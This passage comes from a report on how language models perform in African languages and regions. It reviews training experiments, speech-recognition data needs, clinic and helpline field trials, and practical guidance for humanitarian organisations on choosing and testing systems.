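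Facts were harder to add. In the larger Gemma 3 12B, training on ordinary text raised the translation score from 52.5 to 65.8 but lowered the score on knowledge questions from 48.2 to 46.7. With the full mix of data, the knowledge score was 48.5, only 0.3 points higher than before training. Models also fail to use facts they already have. In the test of national statistics by Afolabi and colleagues, the models answered far fewer questions about the United States correctly in Yoruba than in English.

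Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters more than its earlier exposure to African languages, because Qwen 3 8B started far behind Gemma 3 12B and finished level with it. However, the two models differ in design and training as well as in ability. Within the Qwen family, earlier exposure still helped, but most of its advantage disappeared with training. Qwen 3.5 4B, which had seen more languages than Qwen 3 4B, started 14.5 points ahead and finished 2.2 points ahead after the same training.

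The team also tried adding existing pairs of translated sentences. It collected a billion pairs and kept the best 4 million. Even these did not help Gemma 3 12B, which scored 30.9 in mathematics without them and 29.6 with them. The researchers blame noise in the pairs, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

### How much speech data it takes

CLEAR Global, a charity that works on language and access to information, brought together experiments that trained speech recognition systems on different amounts of data. It estimates that each doubling of the data cuts the word error rate by 19.2%. After one doubling, 80.8% of the errors remain, and after *n* doublings the share is:

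Remaining errors = 0.808ⁿ

The share reaches one half after 3.25 doublings (*n* = 3.25), which requires 2^3.25, or about 9.5, times as much data. A project with 100 hours of recordings would therefore need about 950 hours to halve its error rate.

CLEAR Global stresses that the 19.2% is only an illustration, because it combines a few languages and models. In its own data, later doublings removed only 10% to 12% of the errors. For Kinyarwanda, OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 10.9% after training on 100 hours and 9.8% after 200. A smaller model, Wav2Vec2-BERT, went from 10.9% with 250 hours to 9.6% with 500. For Swahili, Wav2Vec2-BERT's error rate fell from 9.7% with 200 hours to 8.8% with 400. If that slower rate of improvement continued, halving the errors would take between 40 and 120 times as much data.

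The choice of model can greatly reduce the amount of recorded speech needed for training. Whisper reached the same error rate with 100 hours of Kinyarwanda as the smaller model did with 250 hours.

Poor recordings can cancel the benefit of having more of them. The next table shows results for the same model, Wav2Vec2-BERT, in five languages.

| Language | Hours of training data | Word error rate, % | Steady improvement with more data? |
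|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 200 | 9.7 | Yes |
| Kinyarwanda | 250 | 10.9 | Yes |
| Zulu | 250 | 16.3 | Yes |
| Kikuyu | about 140 | 25.2 | No |
| Fulani (Fulfulde) | 120 | 57 | No |

The Kinyarwanda recordings are mostly clear, with one speaker and no background noise. One of the teams also removed 7,000 mislabelled examples before training. In the Kikuyu data, researchers found recordings without transcripts, unexplained tags and two different ways of encoding letters such as *ũ*. The Fulani data are also noisy. Another model, MMS, reduced the Fulani error rate to 40%, still far too high for most uses.

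Bad data are the most likely explanation for the poor results in Kikuyu and Fulani, but the comparison does not prove it. The languages also differ, and Zulu's more complex sounds may explain why it did worse than Kinyarwanda with the same amount of data. If the test recordings have the same faults as the training data, the measured error rates are too high. Researchers could settle whether bad data caused the poor results by retraining the model on corrected Kikuyu transcripts, or on Kinyarwanda transcripts with similar faults added.

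### New data collection

CLEAR Global estimates that 950 hours of recordings could either halve the error rate in a language that already has 100 hours or give nine other languages about 100 hours each. In Kinyarwanda, the first 100 hours were enough for an error rate near 11%. Funders would therefore probably help more people by spreading the recordings over several languages, provided that the quality was good.

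Several programmes cover many languages at once. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the selected projects also include dialects and sign languages, and have uses in health, farming and justice. *Not lost in translation* (African Business, 2026) describes a release in late 2025 by a team with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. CLEAR Global expects current investment to be too small for most of Africa's languages, so its project, also funded by the foundation, tried computer-generated speech as a supplement.

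### Small dedicated models and large general ones

Yu and colleagues found that a model trained for African languages can outperform a general model about twice its size. Their adapted version of Qwen 3 14B averaged 63.6 in the African languages, compared with 60.7 for Gemma 3 27B.

The adapted model's lead came mainly from translation, where it scored 63.8 to Gemma's 48.4, and mathematics, where it scored 45.0 to Gemma's 35.4. Gemma did better on knowledge questions, scoring 55.5 to the adapted model's 52.2, and slightly better at naming topics and recognising intent. An organisation should therefore choose a model by task. The adapted models also have not been trained to follow instructions, so they would need further work before they could run a helpline.

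In an earlier study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B more narrowly, on about 4,000 translated health documents, with mixed results. This model scored 47.8 when translating health documents from English into five African languages, compared with 58.5 for the version Yu and colleagues trained on general text. The health version did better when translating into English, scoring 68.0 compared with 57.3. The modest set of relevant documents helped the model understand the languages more than broad training in them did, but helped it less with writing them.

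Other developers train small models from scratch. *InkubaLM* (Shikwambane, 2024) describes a 400-million-parameter model for five African languages, trained on only 2.4 billion tokens. *UCT researchers build multilingual AI system for SA's official languages* (University of Cape Town, 2026) introduces MzansiLM, which covers South Africa's 11 official written languages.

The boldest claim comes from the South African company Vambo AI, which made MORENA, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 12 African languages (Whitehead, 2026, *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch*). *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that MORENA beat models from Google, Meta and Alibaba that were eight times its size, but Vambo AI made the comparison itself. Those rivals would have had about 12 billion parameters, which is still fairly small,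 so the result is not evidence that MORENA would beat the best commercial models.

Small models can run entirely on phones and laptops, without an internet connection, which is a practical advantage that scores do not measure. *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes models that do this.

### Which causes could also produce a regional gap

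The table shows the type of evidence for each cause of the language gap, and whether that cause could also make a model do worse on one country than on another when all the text is in English.

| Cause | Best evidence | Could it produce a regional gap in English text? |
|---|---|---|
| Little text in the language | Training experiments | No, but too little English text about a country could |
| Language policy | Correlation | Yes, indirectly |
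| Wrong labels and poor text | Audits and comparisons between languages | Unlikely, as English is easy to identify |
| Tokenization | Direct counts for cost, limited experiments for accuracy | Only through unfamiliar names |
| Shared capacity | Training experiments, which found a small effect | No |
| Poor transfer from English | Training experiments and tests of finished models | No |

Language policy could matter because it affects which foreign language people use to write about a country. Officials and newspapers in Nigeria write mostly in English, while those in most of Cameroon write in French. A model's training data would then contain more English text about Nigeria than about Cameroon, even if the two countries had equally active newspapers.

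The way tokenizers split place names is unlikely to explain much of the larger errors. A tokenizer may cut the names of Cameroonian towns into more pieces than "Lagos", but hiding place names changed few of the models' answers in the experiment by Muki and Owolabi.

A shortage of English text about a place is the most plausible of these causes, but it has the weakest evidence. Media coverage was a poor guide to accuracy in the conflict forecasts, and no training experiment here varied the amount of text about a country. The closest evidence comes from the two models trained on ACLED data, which had smaller gaps between Nigeria and Cameroon than the general models. But that training also taught them ACLED's rules and may have included the test events. A proper test would train one copy of a model on extra English reports about Cameroon and another on the same amount of English text about other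 places, then give both new reports from Cameroon and Nigeria with the same mix of events.

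## Systems in use: field trials, audits and surveys

A model's effect on patients depends partly on whether health workers follow its good advice and notice its errors. Studies of systems in use can show whether they do, but these studies are recent and few. PATH, a charity that runs such studies, reports in its overview *Large language models for health equity* that only two published randomised trials of AI for health had taken place in Africa as of January 2024. In the clinic studies published since then in Kenya and Nigeria, the model almost certainly worked in English, so they are better evidence on whether good advice helps patients than on the gap in performance between languages.

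### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 of the clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool, built on GPT-4o, automatically checked their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later to find out whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as having failed if, for example, the patient had needed emergency care.

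Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

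The tool clearly improved the written records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Muriuki (2025) in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. Penda and OpenAI, which supplies the model, carried out that study, and reviewers counted the errors from the records.

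Better records may have improved few outcomes because officers often did not follow the advice. Among 1,000 cases with a red alert, physicians judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% of it. Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one officer, Vyonne Njeri, says a yellow alert led her to listen to a baby's heart, and she heard signs of a defect she would have missed. A baby sent home with that defect might have had no trouble for 14 days, and the trial would then have counted the treatment as a success.

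Physicians who see only the records may also overestimate the improvement. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health extension workers, who wrote a care plan, read a model's comments on it and revised it. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

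Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. The revised plans did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

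The health workers were very satisfied with the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a system works, and a human check does not reliably remove bad advice. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, by Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 36 Nigerian health workers answered questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients preferred the answers written with its help, but a preferred answer may not lead to better treatment.

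The notes in both clinic studies were probably in English, in which case neither study could detect a language gap. Many patients in Nairobi and Kano speak Swahili or Hausa, so the health worker would have translated their words before the model received anything. An aid organisation whose staff speak the local language could use a model in the same way, but the results would not apply to a service that patients use directly.

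### Local knowledge and harmful advice

The Kenyan records do contain errors about local conditions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024, when the same clinics used an earlier version of AI Consult. In one, the model took "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Some of its advice involved tests or medicines the clinics did not have.

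Errors like these could produce a regional gap, but the study had no second country for comparison. They also seem to have been uncommon, since the physicians found advice poorly suited to the patient's social or economic circumstances in only seven consultations.

Potentially harmful advice was more common, appearing in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of these (58%), but acted on helpful advice only 22% of the time. The researchers later re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could follow that advice by changing nothing, while helpful advice usually required a change. The gap may partly reflect this difference rather than greater trust in the model when it was wrong. Follow-up found no patient whom the advice had harmed.

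### Questions asked in Kinyarwanda

A study in Rwanda provides better evidence on language, although the models' answers never reached patients. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 spoken questions in Kinyarwanda from 101 community health workers. Five models and local doctors and nurses answered them. Senior Rwandan doctors rated the answers to 506 questions (401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda) on a five-point scale.

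In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. In Kinyarwanda, the four models that could answer scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English, but still higher than the doctors and nurses. The fifth, the open-weight medical model Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. This is consistent with the benchmarks, where the best commercial models do only slightly worse in the better-supported African languages than in English, and some open-weight models fail almost completely.

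The 0.15-point gap is approximate because the doctors rated different questions in each language. The models also had the help of English instructions, even when the questions were in Kinyarwanda, according to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which uses the same data. Linguists had also corrected the transcripts, so the models did not have to handle misheard words.

The models may have outscored the clinicians partly because they wrote longer answers. Raters appeared to prefer long, structured answers, and the clinicians' shorter ones lost most points for leaving things out. A health worker treating a sick child might prefer a short answer.

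Linguists in the study also checked the machine translation of every question into English. They left 2,711 of GPT-4o's translations unchanged, about 96%, compared with 21% for an older Rwandan system. But in tests by Bansal and colleagues, no system, including GPT-4o, did better than "borderline" at translating Kinyarwanda into English.

Both results could be right, because correct translations can get low automatic scores, and questions about malaria or pregnancy are probably easier than the formal texts in TICO-19. The linguists may also have overlooked some errors, since supervisors checked only a tenth of their work. Still, the Rwandan result is a good reason for an organisation to have speakers assess a sample of its own messages before it rejects a system because of a benchmark score.

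The next step is to test models on real consultations. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced a "silent" trial in Rwanda, in which the model does not influence care. Under the trial's protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, researchers record and transcribe consultations, then give the transcripts to a model. The recordings are likely to include interruptions and half-finished sentences, which prepared questions leave out.

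### Telephone and voice services

In Zambia, the company Viamo runs a phone line with recorded messages on subjects such as health, farming and the news. In May 2023 it began letting selected callers put spoken questions to ChatGPT. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) reports that these callers made an average of 25 calls in the 20 weeks after the launch, up from 5 in the 20 weeks before.

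People clearly wanted to use the service, but the figures do not show whether its answers were right. Callers may ring again because the first answer helped or because they still need a useful one. There was no comparison group, and Viamo had chosen people who preferred English and already used the line. The new service worked only in English, which is the first language of about 2% of Zambians, though many more speak it as a second language. The people who most needed local languages therefore could not use it, although the recorded messages were available in those languages.

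Gooey.AI, which sells a platform for building voice services, has tested how well such services might work in African languages. For *Low-Resource Language Evaluations*, native speakers recorded questions about health, farming and education, and the company ran the recordings through different combinations of speech recognition and language models. The table shows results from April 2026 for health questions in three Nigerian languages. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the times are the approximate wait for a spoken answer. Omnilingual is Meta's speech recognition system, which was also included in the laboratory tests.

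| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Omnilingual | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Omnilingual | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.75 in 17 seconds | 0.65 in 8 seconds | 0.1 in 5 seconds |
| Igbo | 0.7 in 17 seconds | 0.6 in 8 seconds | near 0 in 6 seconds |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 0.6 in 18 seconds | 0.3 in 8 seconds | near 0 in 5 seconds |

Scores were lowest in Fulfulde, as in most of the laboratory tests. In Igbo, adding Omnilingual raised Flash-Lite's score from almost nothing to 0.6, so the model's main problem was recognising the speech. Yet in the laboratory tests Omnilingual got more than half the Igbo words wrong, which would suggest a useless service. The recordings were different, but language models can probably often work out a question from a faulty transcript. Word error rate may therefore make a voice service look worse than it is, at least for questions that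 don't depend on a single name or number.

Callers may not tolerate a delay of seventeen seconds, which is acceptable for a WhatsApp voice message but very long on a phone call. But the faster combination halves the score in Fulfulde.

In December 2025 Gooey.AI tested Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda and reported accuracy of 85% to 96% with answers in 4 to 10 seconds, which it called fast enough for phone services. In Kinyarwanda, a combination using a Rwandan speech recogniser scored about 0.88 in four seconds. Swahili also had combinations suited to phone calls. Kikuyu did worse than the other two, and in its detailed results the company described the Kikuyu delays of 7 to 10 seconds as probably too slow for calls.

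These scores measure success in English, because GPT-5.1 compared each response with an expert's English answer. A score of 0.88 therefore does not mean that 88% of callers would get a correct answer they could understand. The project used 500 recordings in ten languages, or about 50 per language if it divided them evenly. Gooey.AI benefits if customers believe that voice services work, but it publishes its settings, so an organisation can repeat the tests with its own recordings.

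PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a trial of a free phone advice line, built with Viamo, for 100 health workers in Kano and Oyo states. The plan was to cover about 3,000 patient consultations. Medical experts read the transcripts on the same day and phone the health worker if any advice was unsafe. This review should reveal dangerous answers that a count of calls would miss.

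### Who paid, and what they compared

The table shows how differently these studies measured success.

| Study | Language the model worked in | Comparison | Who paid for or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenyan trial | Almost certainly English | Clinical officers without the tool | Gates Foundation paid; OpenAI gave Penda computing credits |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Almost certainly English | The same health workers' first plans | Gates Foundation and World Bank paid |
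| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | English and Kinyarwanda | Local doctors and nurses | PATH and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda took part |
| Deshpande, Zambia | English | The same callers before the launch | UK government paid; the mobile industry body GSMA wrote it with Viamo |
| *Low-Resource Language Evaluations* | Several African languages, with reference answers in English | Other combinations of models | Gooey.AI ran it with Gates Foundation support |

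The companies' own studies gave some of the most favourable results. Penda and OpenAI found fewer errors and Viamo found more calls, while the randomised trial in Kenya found no clear benefit to patients. This difference doesn't prove bias, because the number of calls and the errors in records are easier to change than patients' health. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda, yet the trial reported a result that did not favour Penda's product.

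### Which sources AI systems cite

Aid workers also use general chatbots to learn about a crisis. In August 2026, African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* reported an audit of the sources that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity cite. The author asked the chatbots in English about ten subjects, including conflict, hunger and access to water, in ten African countries.

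Of 1,083 citations that the author could verify, 60 (5.5%) were to organisations based in the country concerned, and 68.8% were to United Nations agencies and other multilateral bodies. Some of the systems did not show all their sources, but ChatGPT did, and its pattern was similar, with 7.2% of its citations to local organisations.

Kenyan organisations received 31 of the 60 local citations, Somali organisations received one and Sudanese organisations received none. The 100 citations on the Democratic Republic of the Congo also included no local sources. If the true local share there were 5.5%, finding none in 100 would be very unlikely, although citations from the same answer are not fully independent.

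Language is a plausible reason for the contrast, since Kenyan organisations publish mostly in English, while many Congolese ones use French and many Sudanese ones use Arabic. The contrast could also arise because Nairobi hosts the regional offices of many aid organisations, and because groups working in a war have less time and money for publishing. Asking about Congo in French and about Sudan in Arabic would help separate these explanations.

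The audit measured which sources users see. It did not check whether the answers were correct or count the suitable local sources available for each question. A United Nations report may rely on information that local staff collected, so an answer can draw on local knowledge without crediting it. However, five organisations accounted for 40.3% of all citations, so two chatbots that agree about a crisis may be repeating the same report.

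### Translation at an emergency call centre

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) reports on a visit to an emergency call centre in Ohio, United States, that had begun accepting text messages in 55 languages. Software translates each message for a dispatcher and translates the reply back. Staff cannot check the translations, so they work around them. The supplier had given the centre no accuracy data, and no human translator checked the messages, even afterwards.

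Two native speakers tried the service, and both had trouble. The software handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The Nepali tester did not know how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the characters he needed.

Staff cope by relying on the service as little as possible. They ask anyone who texts whether it is safe to call, because on a call they can hear distress and background noise and use a human interpreter. Interpreters helped with about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024. But someone hiding from an attacker may be unable to speak and would have to depend on the translation.

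The software also removes a chance to catch translation errors. The dispatcher sees both the original and the translation but usually cannot read the original. The person in danger might know enough English to notice a mistake, but never sees the translation and is not told that a machine produced it.

The study draws on two meetings at the centre and gives no error rate. Its findings are still relevant to African languages, because their speakers also mix languages and use informal spelling. A translation benchmark of carefully written sentences would not reveal either problem the two testers found. An aid organisation in a remote area may also have no interpreter to use instead.

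### People and failures missing from the evidence

User surveys often leave out the people a service has failed. TheCable's *WhatsApp chatbot helping Nigerian families cut through layers of vaccine misinformation* reports that 76.6% of respondents would recommend a vaccine chatbot to friends or family. Only 244 people completed the survey, under 2% of the roughly 15,000 users that the article's figures imply. A parent who gave up because the chatbot misunderstood a question would probably not have responded. The article does not say whether the chatbot uses a language model, but a survey about one that does would have the same problem.

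The clinic studies are selective in a different way, because Penda's clinics are urban and private, with reliable computers, regular training and laboratories. A rural public clinic might benefit more because its staff have less support, or it might benefit less because it lacks the tests and medicines that a model recommends. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) tried a tool for newborn care at two public facilities in Kenya, but they describe their work as an early-stage evaluation.

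Organisations also have more reason to announce a service than to report that it failed. Jhpiego, a health charity, has announced an AI hotline with Viamo for caregivers in Mozambique. Dimagi's *40,000 Health Workers, One AI-Powered Lifeline* describes an AI-supported call centre built for Ethiopia's health extension workers. In allAfrica's *The WhatsApp Chat That Could End a Health Crisis*, the Nigerian organisation HelpMum describes its own chatbots for mothers. These accounts show that such services are spreading, but not that their advice is accurate in the languages people use.

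None of these field studies tested how well models sort conflict reports. The evidence that models do worse on Cameroon than on Nigeria therefore comes from an experiment, and the clinic results do not show whether analysts would catch the models' errors in their daily work.

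## What the evidence implies for humanitarian organisations

A model's wrong answer does harm when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. The amount of harm depends on who sees the answer, whether they can check it and how soon anyone would notice the mistake. An organisation should estimate that harm for each use before deciding how many errors it can accept.

### How an error leads to harm

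Suppose a model labels a report of gunmen killing villagers as a protest. The village is then missing from the monthly map of attacks on civilians, which staff consult when deciding where to send a mobile clinic. They have no reason to open the original report, so the error may last until another source describes the attack.

A false alarm is easier to discover, because someone usually goes to look, but it can do damage first. An agency that withdraws its staff after a false forecast of violence leaves patients without a clinic, and staff who see many false alarms may ignore a true one. Muki and Owolabi also describe a political risk in places such as Cameroon's English-speaking regions, where people dispute the line between peaceful dissent and armed conflict. If a model wrongly attributes violence to a non-state group, its label could make a harsh government response look objectively justified.

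A mistranslated instruction can harm many people at once. Parents must dissolve a standard sachet of rehydration salts in a litre of water. If a translated notice has "cup" instead of "litre", the solution will be dangerously salty for a child with diarrhoea. The parents and the office that sent the notice may both be unable to spot the mistake.

A low urgency rating does harm by delaying the response. Suppose a helpline has 200 messages waiting and can answer 50 a day. If staff answer in order of arrival, the average wait is about two days. A message that a model ranks last waits four days, and longer if higher-ranked messages keep arriving. A poor ranking can therefore be worse for some callers than answering in order of arrival.

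When a model misses an attack or rates an urgent message too low, the organisation rarely receives a complaint, so a log of known errors will undercount these mistakes. To find them, staff have to read a random sample of the reports and messages that the model set aside.

### How uneven errors distort aid

If an agency divides $1 million among five regions in proportion to the number of attacks on civilians, and each region has had 100 attacks, each should get $200,000. But if the agency relies on a model that finds 95 of the attacks in each of four regions and only 50 in the fifth, the fifth region gets 50/430 of the money, about $116,000, while each of the others gets about $221,000. This happens even though the model has found 86% of all the attacks (430 of 500).

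If the model had missed 14% of attacks in every region, the division of aid would have been correct. When dividing aid, equal error rates across regions can matter more than high average accuracy. False alarms distort the shares the other way, shifting money towards the region with more of them.

An agency that knows the model's recall in each region can partly correct the totals. If local tests show that the model finds half the attacks in one region, 50 recorded attacks there suggest about 100 real ones. This correction restores the region's share of the budget, but it does not identify the villages where the model missed attacks.

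### When people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. An analyst may accept a wrong label despite evidence against it, or overlook an attack because the model did not flag it. Both mistakes weaken human review, the usual safeguard against model errors.

The evidence that people defer to machines more than to other people is mixed. Muki and Owolabi warn that analysts defer to algorithms, citing Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023). But in three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert, though people might still rely too much on both.

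In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians ignored most of the model's helpful advice and adopted at least part of most of its harmful advice. They seem to have struggled to tell good advice from bad, which is a different problem from trusting the model too much. Similarly, telling analysts to be sceptical will not help them check a translation from Lingala if they cannot read the language.

*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a manual step that makes reviewers consider an answer before it goes further. It also recommends having staff record a short reason for accepting or rejecting the answer, and displaying the model's confidence if available. Displaying confidence could backfire, because the general models in the Nigeria and Cameroon experiment were often confident when wrong. Organisations should check confidence scores against local answers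 before displaying them.

Reviewers could also label some reports before seeing the model's answer, so that it cannot influence them. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, a manager could add 40 reports known to be mislabelled to the queue. If reviewers correct only 14, they are catching 35% of such errors, and the organisation should not rely on them to catch the rest.

### Choosing a system

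The table compares the main options. The entries are general tendencies, since a particular model or language can be an exception.

| Option | Cost | Reliability | Data protection | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | Low to start, then a fee for each use | Usually best in African languages, but can change with an update | Data go to an outside company | Needed |
| Open-weight model | No fee for each use, but needs equipment and technical staff | Small models are often poor in African languages, large ones better | Data can stay with the organisation | Not needed if it runs locally |
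| Domain-adapted model | Needs labelled examples and retraining | Can be very good at one task, less certain on new kinds of data | Data can stay with the organisation | Not needed if it runs locally |
| Simple statistical model | Very low | A useful baseline for forecasts, but cannot translate or converse | Often needs only totals, without names | Needed only to update data |
| Human translators | Rises with the amount of work | Best for messages where an error is dangerous, if they are qualified | Depends on whom they are and how they handle data | Not needed if they are on site |

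Fees for commercial models can be low for short messages, although Nemkova and colleagues describe them as costly. At the price Somide used, $2.50 per million tokens, the input for 100,000 Amharic messages of 30 words each would cost about $190, including a 500-token instruction with each message. The model's replies would cost extra, and long documents or extended reasoning could raise the bill considerably. A small helpline will probably spend more on wages for the people who test and supervise the system than on fees.

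Ticona and Anastasopoulos point out that an open-weight model also stays the same until its user changes it, whereas a company can update or withdraw a commercial model. Running the model locally avoids sending sensitive crisis data through a company's service, which could break data protection rules or lose a community's trust. But keeping data on a laptop is no safer than keeping it on a company's server if the laptop is stolen and the data, such as a list of witnesses, is unencrypted. The organisation also has to find and fix faults itself, because there is no supplier to report them to.

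Free software still costs money to look after. The non-profit behind KoboToolbox, a free tool that aid organisations use to collect data, writes in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026) that open-source tools do not automatically become trustworthy. They need maintenance, documentation, training and support, and so does an open-weight model.

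McElhinney and colleagues consider commercial models often suitable for low-risk internal work but often "the wrong default" for services that communities use directly, because an organisation cannot inspect such a model and depends on its supplier's terms. But in language tests, commercial models tend to understand African languages much better than small open-weight models do. An agency serving Somali speakers may therefore have to choose between a model it can inspect and one that understands its callers. If it chooses the second, strict limits on what the service may answer would reduce the risk.

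A large open-weight model on a rented or shared server is a possible compromise. DeepSeek-V3, which Nemkova and colleagues describe as open-source but count as commercial, performed nearly as well as the other commercial models in their tests. They say that organisations cannot match commercial reliability simply by choosing a larger open-weight model, but they tested only two small models that they classed as open-weight. Several organisations could share the cost of running a large one, though they would need a connection to the server and an agreement on who may see the data.

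A domain-adapted model is the best starting point for sorting conflict reports, provided it does well on events more recent than its training data. An agency that forecasts violence should start with a simple statistical model and add a language model only if it improves the forecasts.

The case for using language models is stronger for analysing interviews in English. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models to identify the main unmet need in 150 invented interviews with refugees in a camp. Several models matched the researchers' agreed answers about as well as experienced human coders do. The models differed in how well they recognised discrimination, threats to physical safety and needs that a speaker only implied. Marston and colleagues recommend concentrating human review on the categories where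 a mistake would do the most harm.

These results do not carry over to interviews in African languages, because every transcript was in English. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts from the researchers' outlines, and text written by a model may be easier for other models to interpret than a real interview. Most of the team also works at KoboToolbox, which has built AI coding into its platform. The team reduced the risk of bias by not letting the people who set the right answers help design the models' instructions, and by publishing results for all 46 models.

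### Testing before use

An organisation can use benchmark scores to decide which systems to try, but it needs to test them locally before choosing one. It should test for gaps between languages separately from gaps between regions, because comparing Hausa messages from one region with English messages from another would mix the two.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model makes more errors in Somali than in Swahili. It would want to notice a difference between a 20% error rate and a 30% one. The number of separate test items needed in each language is approximately:

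n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. With the example's figures:

n = 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

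The agency needs about 290 items in each language, or 580 altogether. With only 50 in each, it would detect the same difference about one time in five. The table shows how the number of items needed changes with the error rates.

| Error rates to tell apart | Items needed in each language |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
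| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |

Testing both languages with translations of the same messages can reduce the work, because some messages are hard in any language. If a model with these error rates fails on the same 16% of messages in both languages, about 140 messages are enough. But the translations must be good, and translated messages tend to be tidier than real ones, so the agency should also test some original messages in each language.

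The test needs enough of the cases that matter most, such as emergencies. If one message in ten is an emergency, a sample of 290 messages contains only about 29, too few to estimate reliably how many the model misses. The agency should add more emergency messages to the test and report the results for them separately. Even if the model handles 290 emergency messages without a mistake, its true failure rate on such messages could still be about 1%.

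Test messages should resemble real ones, including messages with mixed languages or spelling mistakes and voice notes from noisy places. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a study in which models judged the urgency of health messages in South Asian languages less well when they were written in Latin letters. Amharic and Arabic speakers also type in Latin letters, so testing only in the standard script could miss a similar problem.

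An organisation's records of conversations with people seeking help are a good source of realistic test examples. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) proposes that aid organisations, communities and technologists work together to use the language data from such conversations. However, someone who sent a message to get help may not have agreed to let it be used to test software. McElhinney and colleagues advise organisations to assess consent and protection first, and to keep test data separate from training data. Speakers could also write new messages based on typical cases, which avoids exposing a real person's story.

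### Human review by region and language

An organisation that lets a model decide some cases alone should set the confidence threshold separately for each region. At a threshold of 0.9, about 5% of Mistral's automatic decisions on Nigeria were wrong, compared with 19% of those on Cameroon. The organisation could label several hundred local reports and, for each country, find the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within the same limit. It should then check that threshold on other reports, because a threshold usually performs better on the reports used to choose it than on new ones. If no threshold meets the limit for a country, people should read every report from there.

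The staff budget has to reflect the thresholds for human review. Regions where the model is less reliable will need more reviewers, and an organisation that assigns the same number to every region will build up a backlog in the regions that need review most.

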